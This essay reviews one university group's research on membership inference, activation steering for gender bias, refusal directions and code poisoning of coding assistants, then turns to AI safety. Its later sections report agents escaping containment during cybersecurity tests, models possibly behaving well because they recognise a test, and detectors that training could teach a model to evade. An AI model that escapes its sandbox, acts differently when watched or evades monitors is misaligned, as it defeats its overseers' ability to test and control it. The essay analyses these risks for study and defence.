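Other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7 on language models. They had taken members from before a model's training data cutoff and non-members from after it. This guarantees that the non-members weren't in the training data, but it also means that they mention newer events and use newer words. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The reference attack's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, with the same model and attack. Duan and colleagues couldn't repeat the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether dates accounted for all of the difference between those results and their own.

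The same problem turned up later that year in a paper that won a best paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. In *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed adjusting a model's word probabilities for how common each word is, and tested the method on patents from different periods. Anshuman Suri, who had co-led the Pythia study, and Pratyush Maini tried the method on matched Wikipedia texts in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, published in ICLR Blogposts. It scored 0.542 on a Pythia model, about the same as using the loss alone, and between 0.492 and 0.600 on the three models they tested.

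Suri and Maini also ran a control, giving the method two sets of texts from different sources, neither of which the models had trained on. An attack that detects membership should score about 0.5 here, because there are no members to find, but this one scored between 0.637 and 0.689. The method can therefore score above chance without detecting membership. UVA Security Research Group's *Reassessing EMNLP 2024’s Best Paper* describes success on mismatched sets as a sign of distribution inference, "not necessarily membership inference". It also says the experiments show that the patent benchmark is a false measure, which goes a little too far, because Suri and Maini ran both tests on Wikipedia text, not patents.

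### What weak attacks leave open

Near-random scores may mean that the models leak little or that the attacks are weak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with up to a billion weights. Their attack compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 similar models, some of which were trained on that text. It clearly beat guessing, so weak attacks probably explain part of the earlier failure. But with ordinary training, its AUC stayed between 0.547 and 0.699. Training one small model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

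This supports Duan and colleagues on the average text, but some texts leak far more. In an extraction attack, the attacker gets a model to reproduce its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim passages from books still in copyright, including *The Hobbit* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), it is well established that some models, both open and commercial, have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text.

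These results are compatible with an AUC near 0.5. Duan and colleagues averaged over random samples, most of which had probably appeared about once in the models' training data, whereas copies and quotations of a famous novel appear on many websites. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply as a piece of sensitive information appears more often in later training, but that the point where this happens varies a lot between models and even between training runs. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between success at membership inference and at extraction, so passing one test is little evidence of passing the other. Evans's 2021 remark that inference attacks have limited power was fair for the classifiers his group had tested, but it doesn't show that a language model will keep a phone number private when the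 number appears on hundreds of web pages. By 2024, Evans was asking how well the traditional measures work for language models, in *How can we know when our models reveal too much?*

### From privacy audits to safety claims

Evans draws these lessons only for privacy, but the base-rate arithmetic also applies to other claims that an AI system is safe. Suppose a company's monitor catches 90% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If 100 conversations in a million are malicious, it will flag 90 of them along with 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A developer who reports only the 90% and the 1% leaves out the share of flags that are correct, which people need to know to judge whether they can act on the flags.

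Suri and Maini's control would be just as useful for testing a detector of lies told by language models. If the honest answers in the test come from one source and the dishonest ones from another, the detector may have learned to recognise the source. Running the detector on honest answers from both sources would show whether it had. A failed attack also gives only a lower bound on the danger, as it did for the defences that adaptive attacks later broke.

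A test result may not even hold for the next version of the same model. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes three models that had memorised email addresses from the Enron email archive. Further training on factual questions that contained no personal data made the addresses easier to extract. The models' reasoning and refusals of harmful requests stayed largely the same, so the usual checks before a release would not have revealed the change. The experiment covered only one kind of personal data, but it gives developers a good reason to repeat privacy tests after the last round of training.

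## Large language models and claims that they are safe

Late in 2025, Evans gave a talk at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, mostly about the work of Hannah Cyberey, a recent doctoral graduate of his group. In the abstract, posted by the Security Research Group, he wrote that language models increasingly influence what people write, think and do, while our ability to measure and control them is "inadequate". He proposed working on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and answering it. He said that a simple change to these numbers while the model runs can reduce gender bias and control censorship "without degrading overall model utility".

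His group's earlier attacks and defences had mostly used only a model's inputs and outputs. The newer work is also more about fairness than about attackers, though Evans treats the subjects as connected. In October 2025 he was a guest on a programme about how trustworthy AI depends on security, privacy, fairness and explainability (Security Research Group, *AI Exchange Podcast*, 2025).

### Finding a concept vector

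A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activation. Some concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, so that the further an activation lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A concept vector is an estimate of such a direction. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) looked for a concept vector that runs from male to female. They presented a later version of the paper at EMNLP that November.

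They gave a model a sentence, asked which gender it described and supplied the start of the answer, such as "The gender described is". They then compared the probabilities of the possible next words:

s(x) = P(female words) − P(male words)

The female words included "she", "woman" and "girls". A score near 1 means the model will almost certainly answer with a female word, and a score near −1 means the same for a male word. Prompts scoring above 0.05 went into a female set, those below −0.05 into a male set and the rest into a neutral set. The sorting used the model's own answers, so nobody had to label the prompts by hand.

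At each layer, the researchers took the activation h(x) of the prompt's last token and subtracted the average activation of the neutral prompts, h₀. They averaged the results over the female set, giving more weight to prompts with higher scores:

v_F = Σ s(x) · (h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x)

They did the same for the male set, scaled both averages to length 1, and subtracted one from the other. The most widely used method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other, without weights or neutral prompts.

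This produced one candidate vector per layer. To choose one, the researchers took new prompts and measured how far each activation lay along the vector (its projection). They picked the layer where the projection's sign best matched the sign of s(x), giving the most weight to mismatches on strongly gendered prompts.

To steer the model, they changed the activations at that layer while it was reading:

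h′ = h + λ × (projection of h on v)

If an activation lies 3 units towards "female", setting λ to −1 moves it to 0, and setting λ to −2 moves it to 3 units towards "male". A sentence with a strong gender signal gets a large correction, and a neutral one gets almost none. The older approach, which adds a fixed amount to every activation, would correct some sentences too much and others too little.

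### What steering achieved

Cyberey and colleagues tested eight open models with 1.8 to 13 billion weights, using up to 800 prompts from each set to find the vectors. Their bias score is the root mean square of s(x) over 1,600 new prompts, so a score of 0 means the model shows no bias in either direction on any of them. Five of the models show the range of results.

| Model | Correlation of projection with s(x) | Bias before | Bias after, difference-in-means | Bias after, new method |
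|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The new method did better than difference-in-means on six of the eight models, tied on one and did slightly worse on Ministral-8B. Varying the 0.05 cutoff between 0.01 and 0.3 changed the final bias scores by less than 0.05.

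The table only loosely supports the researchers' claim that the correlation is a good indicator of how well steering will work. Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same correlation, yet steering removed nearly all the measured bias from one and only half from the other. A vector can predict a model's answer very well and still be poor at changing it.

The bias score also measures something broader than prejudice. About half of the data set kept explicit words such as "she" or "woman", and for those sentences a score near 1 or −1 is correct. Steering the score to 0 removes accurate information about gender along with any stereotype. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad, and say that bias in this sense may or may not be harmful. The experiments in this version of the paper don't measure general ability, so they can't support the statement in the Wisconsin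 abstract that the model keeps its overall utility.

In a harder test, the researchers applied a vector found on one task to another. They used the gender vector from Qwen-1.8B, the smallest model, on sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. The projections still correlated with the model's preference for "she" or "he", at 0.82. However, nearly all of them had shifted towards "female", even for sentences where the model preferred "he", so steering corrected the male-leaning sentences too little. Changing λ from −1 to −1.5 didn't help, but moving the zero point by subtracting the average activation of a third of the new sentences did.

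In the other transfer test, the researchers asked the model what a person with a given first name does for work in a setting such as a hospital. The question didn't state a gender, but the projections matched the gender usually associated with the name. Steering, again with a new zero point, narrowed most of the largest gaps in how often the model gave men and women job titles such as "nurse" and "software engineer".

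### Refusals, scarce places and poisoned code

Cyberey and Evans used related techniques to study censorship in an April 2025 paper. The Security Research Group says the paper is about refusal and "thought suppression", in which a model that normally reasons before it answers skips the reasoning on certain subjects. Cyberey and Evans found internal directions that track both behaviours and can be used to strengthen or weaken either. Evans titled a post about the work "Is Taiwan a Country?", a question that a government may not want a model to answer.

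Whether this counts as censorship depends on what the model was asked. A refusal to discuss Taiwan and a refusal to help someone make a weapon may look alike inside the model, and people have to decide which to keep. The finding also weakens any safety claim that rests on refusals by an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the activations. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least stop customers from doing so.

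Evans's group also found that common bias metrics fail to predict who is harmed when a model's scores are used to allocate something scarce. In an invented example, ten men and ten women apply for five interviews. A model gives five of the men a score of 9, the other five men a 1, and every woman a 5. Both groups average 5, so a metric that compares averages shows no bias, yet men get all five interviews. If there were twenty interviews, every applicant would get one and the same scores would harm nobody. This fits Cyberey's argument in the doctoral thesis that a model's reliability should be judged in relation to its intended use.

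Evans's concern about poisoning is closer to traditional security. He had worked with researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Santa Barbara, on TrojanPuzzle, an attack that plants material in the training data of coding assistants so that they later suggest insecure code. Tools that scan the training data for known dangerous code miss this material. In August 2024 the reporter Rob Lemos asked Evans about CodeBreaker, another group's attack, which disguises insecure code so that it still works but major analysis tools don't flag it. According to a paraphrase reproduced by the Security Research Group, Evans said that CodeBreaker showed that more realistic attacks were possible and that developers need their own tools to detect malicious code. Lemos's article also advised developers to read a model's suggestions critically. That was practical when an assistant offered a few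 lines at a time, but it is much harder when an agent writes the whole program.

### What Evans told students in 2026

Evans has discussed the future of AI more in his teaching than in his research papers. He taught a graduate seminar on generative AI in 2023, a course on AI and law with the law professor Thomas Nachbar in 2025, and an undergraduate course, "AI and Humanity", in spring 2026. According to the University of Virginia syllabus, the undergraduate course focuses on unintended harms and intended abuses. Its topics include "safety", but the stated focus leaves out the other kind of harm Evans listed in 2018, AI beyond human control. Students wrote up each class, and according to *Class Blogs*, Evans reviewed their posts and could ask for changes before publishing them. The posts are therefore better evidence of his views than ordinary lecture notes, though most of the wording is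 the students'.

In April, a student asked Evans for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI will end humanity. Bernas, O'Dwyer and colleagues report in *Class 25* that he answered "essentially 0" and that he thought the question distracts people from working to solve problems.

Evans had already taught a class on failed predictions in March. Hossain, Chen and colleagues write in *Class 16* that he used the example of Paul Ehrlich, who forecast in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following two decades. Better seeds, irrigation and fertiliser helped to prevent this. The students' summary is that "doomerism is dangerous and defeatist", though they add that optimists needn't ignore real harms. In his own note for the class, also in *Class 16*, Evans advises anyone opening Ehrlich's book to keep a "barf bag" nearby. He was warmer about the mathematician John von Neumann,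 who asked in a 1955 essay whether humanity could survive its technology and hoped that patience, flexibility and intelligence would be enough. A magazine had called the essay "characteristically pessimistic", and Evans wrote in *Readings for Week 8* that this "grossly mischaracterizes" both the essay and its author.

Evans is also sceptical of optimistic forecasts. In January, he discussed Anthropic head Dario Amodei's hope that AI could help end global poverty within five to ten years. *Class 4*, by Hossain, Chen and colleagues, reports that he thought this too optimistic because poverty is largely not a problem of technology. His example was the inventor Dean Kamen, who designed a water purifier for poor countries and a drinks machine for Coca-Cola. The drinks machines are widespread, but unsafe water still kills large numbers of people. Evans himself predicted in 2014 that poverty would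 end within 15 years, and in a note he added to the April post he said he was "a bit embarrassed" about it.

Failed forecasts are weak evidence for a probability near zero. Ehrlich's error shows that a confident prediction of disaster can be wrong, but nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the record of past predictions was bound to look reassuring. Hunger also fell partly because people took the danger seriously and worked on it. Distraction is a reason to spend less time on the question, but it has no bearing on the answer. A probability near zero is also hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin abstract, since someone who can't adequately measure or control a system has little direct evidence that it is safe. The two views are compatible if ending humanity would require many further things to go wrong, but the students record no such argument.

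Evans was more cautious about responsibility and law. One February class discussed whether developers should be responsible for how people use their models. Bernas, O'Dwyer and colleagues report in *Class 12* that he asked who counts as the developer, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the service. He said that courts had rarely held software vendors liable, even for clear harm caused by careless work. New regulation might settle some questions, but it might also give a defence to a vendor that followed the rules and still hurt someone.

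Two days later, Evans presented the news that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development if its models became too risky. Lifland, Thodupunuri and colleagues report the company's reason, which was that competitors wouldn't pause, but no opinion from Evans. He also isn't recorded as saying whether laboratories should pause, or how they should align a model, in the posts on the classes about AI forecasts, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, von Neumann and doomerism, or in the post on the April question session. He came closest in a history of nuclear weapons. According to *Class 15*, by Ramaka, Pavuloori and colleagues, early test bans left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably distinguish them from earthquakes. A faster way of computing the frequencies in a signal made that possible, and a comprehensive treaty followed in 1996. Anyone proposing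 a pause on AI would face a similar difficulty, because a government would have to detect training to enforce a limit on it.

### When the model is the attacker

Evans's threat models nearly always put the attacker outside the system. Alignment researchers also worry that a model nobody is attacking may do something its developers never wanted. Amodei takes this worry seriously. According to the students' summary of the essay, he thinks that models are unpredictable and that it is hard to confirm whether they are aligned, though he doesn't think they are bound to seek power.

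Poisoning lies between the two cases. An attacker plants the data but may be long gone by the time the model suggests insecure code, so the developer has a model that misbehaves on its own. The developer would face much the same problem if the fault had arisen by accident during training. Either way, the model can pass every test that leaves out the circumstances in which it goes wrong.

Containment also applies to AI safety. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped containment during tests on cybersecurity tasks. An engineer repairing such a test environment has to check which networks and passwords the agent can reach, as with a human intruder. The engineer doesn't need to settle whether the agent had aims of its own, because an agent told to break into one computer may get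 out just by pursuing its task too broadly.

The escapes are a problem for the view that AI will be easy to control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They could fairly reply that the companies found the failures in tests and that building a better enclosure is ordinary engineering, but the enclosures failed at four of the best-resourced developers.

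Testing a model against outside attackers differs from testing whether the model itself will misbehave. When Xu and colleagues attacked PDFrate, they played the attacker, and the classifier scored a file the same way whoever had sent it. But a model being tested for its own misbehaviour may behave well because it recognises the test, and models do sometimes write that they may be in one. Such a remark doesn't show that the model would otherwise have behaved worse, but it leaves testers unsure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is what they most need to know to predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

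A threat model must also specify the attacker's goal, and nobody knows what a misbehaving AI model would be trying to do. Engineers can assume the worst and restrict what the AI model is able to do, but this makes it less useful. Unlike a bank defending against a burglar, they can also copy the AI model, run it thousands of times from the same starting point and read every number it computes.

### Whether looking inside helps

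Amodei has described a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. This could help testers, because a model might give the expected answers when it detects signs of a test, and its activations could reveal that detection. The experiment with first names is a small example of activations revealing more than the text, since the model answered with only a job title but its activations showed which gender it had inferred.

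Gender was easy to find, however, because the researchers could sort the prompts by the model's answers. To find a vector for deception in the same way, they would need examples in which they already knew the model was deceiving them, and they couldn't identify these from the answers of a model that deceives well. Researchers can tell a model to lie, but lying on request may look different inside the model from lying unprompted.

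The shifting zero point is another obstacle, because an alarm set on laboratory prompts could stay silent in real use or go off constantly, just as the gender vector classified nearly every pronoun sentence as female. Cyberey and colleagues corrected the vector's zero point with examples from the new task. Someone looking for rare misbehaviour in real use can reset the zero point with ordinary examples, but may have no confirmed cases of misbehaviour to check the result against.

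A vector meant to represent "this is a test" would have the same problem that misled some membership inference studies. If a model suspects nearly every test, researchers must take their examples of an unsuspecting model from ordinary conversations, and the vector may then distinguish two styles of prompt instead of two states of the model. Developers who train a model until a detector based on this vector no longer flags it may teach the model to evade the detector, much as adaptive attacks evaded feature squeezing.

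More ambitious methods have had discouraging results so far. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a commentator's survey of the field, reports that attempts to use detailed maps of a model's internal features for tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. This is evidence against those maps more than against measuring a model's internals in general, since a single concept vector is itself a fairly simple tool.

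Steering allows an experiment that observation alone doesn't. A tester could weaken the internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, and weakening unrelated signals has no such effect, the earlier good behaviour probably depended on the model suspecting a test. If nothing changes, the tester has learned much less, because steering may not have removed the signal's whole effect. The vector for Llama-3.1-8B tracked the model's answers almost perfectly, but steering with it left half of the measured bias in place.
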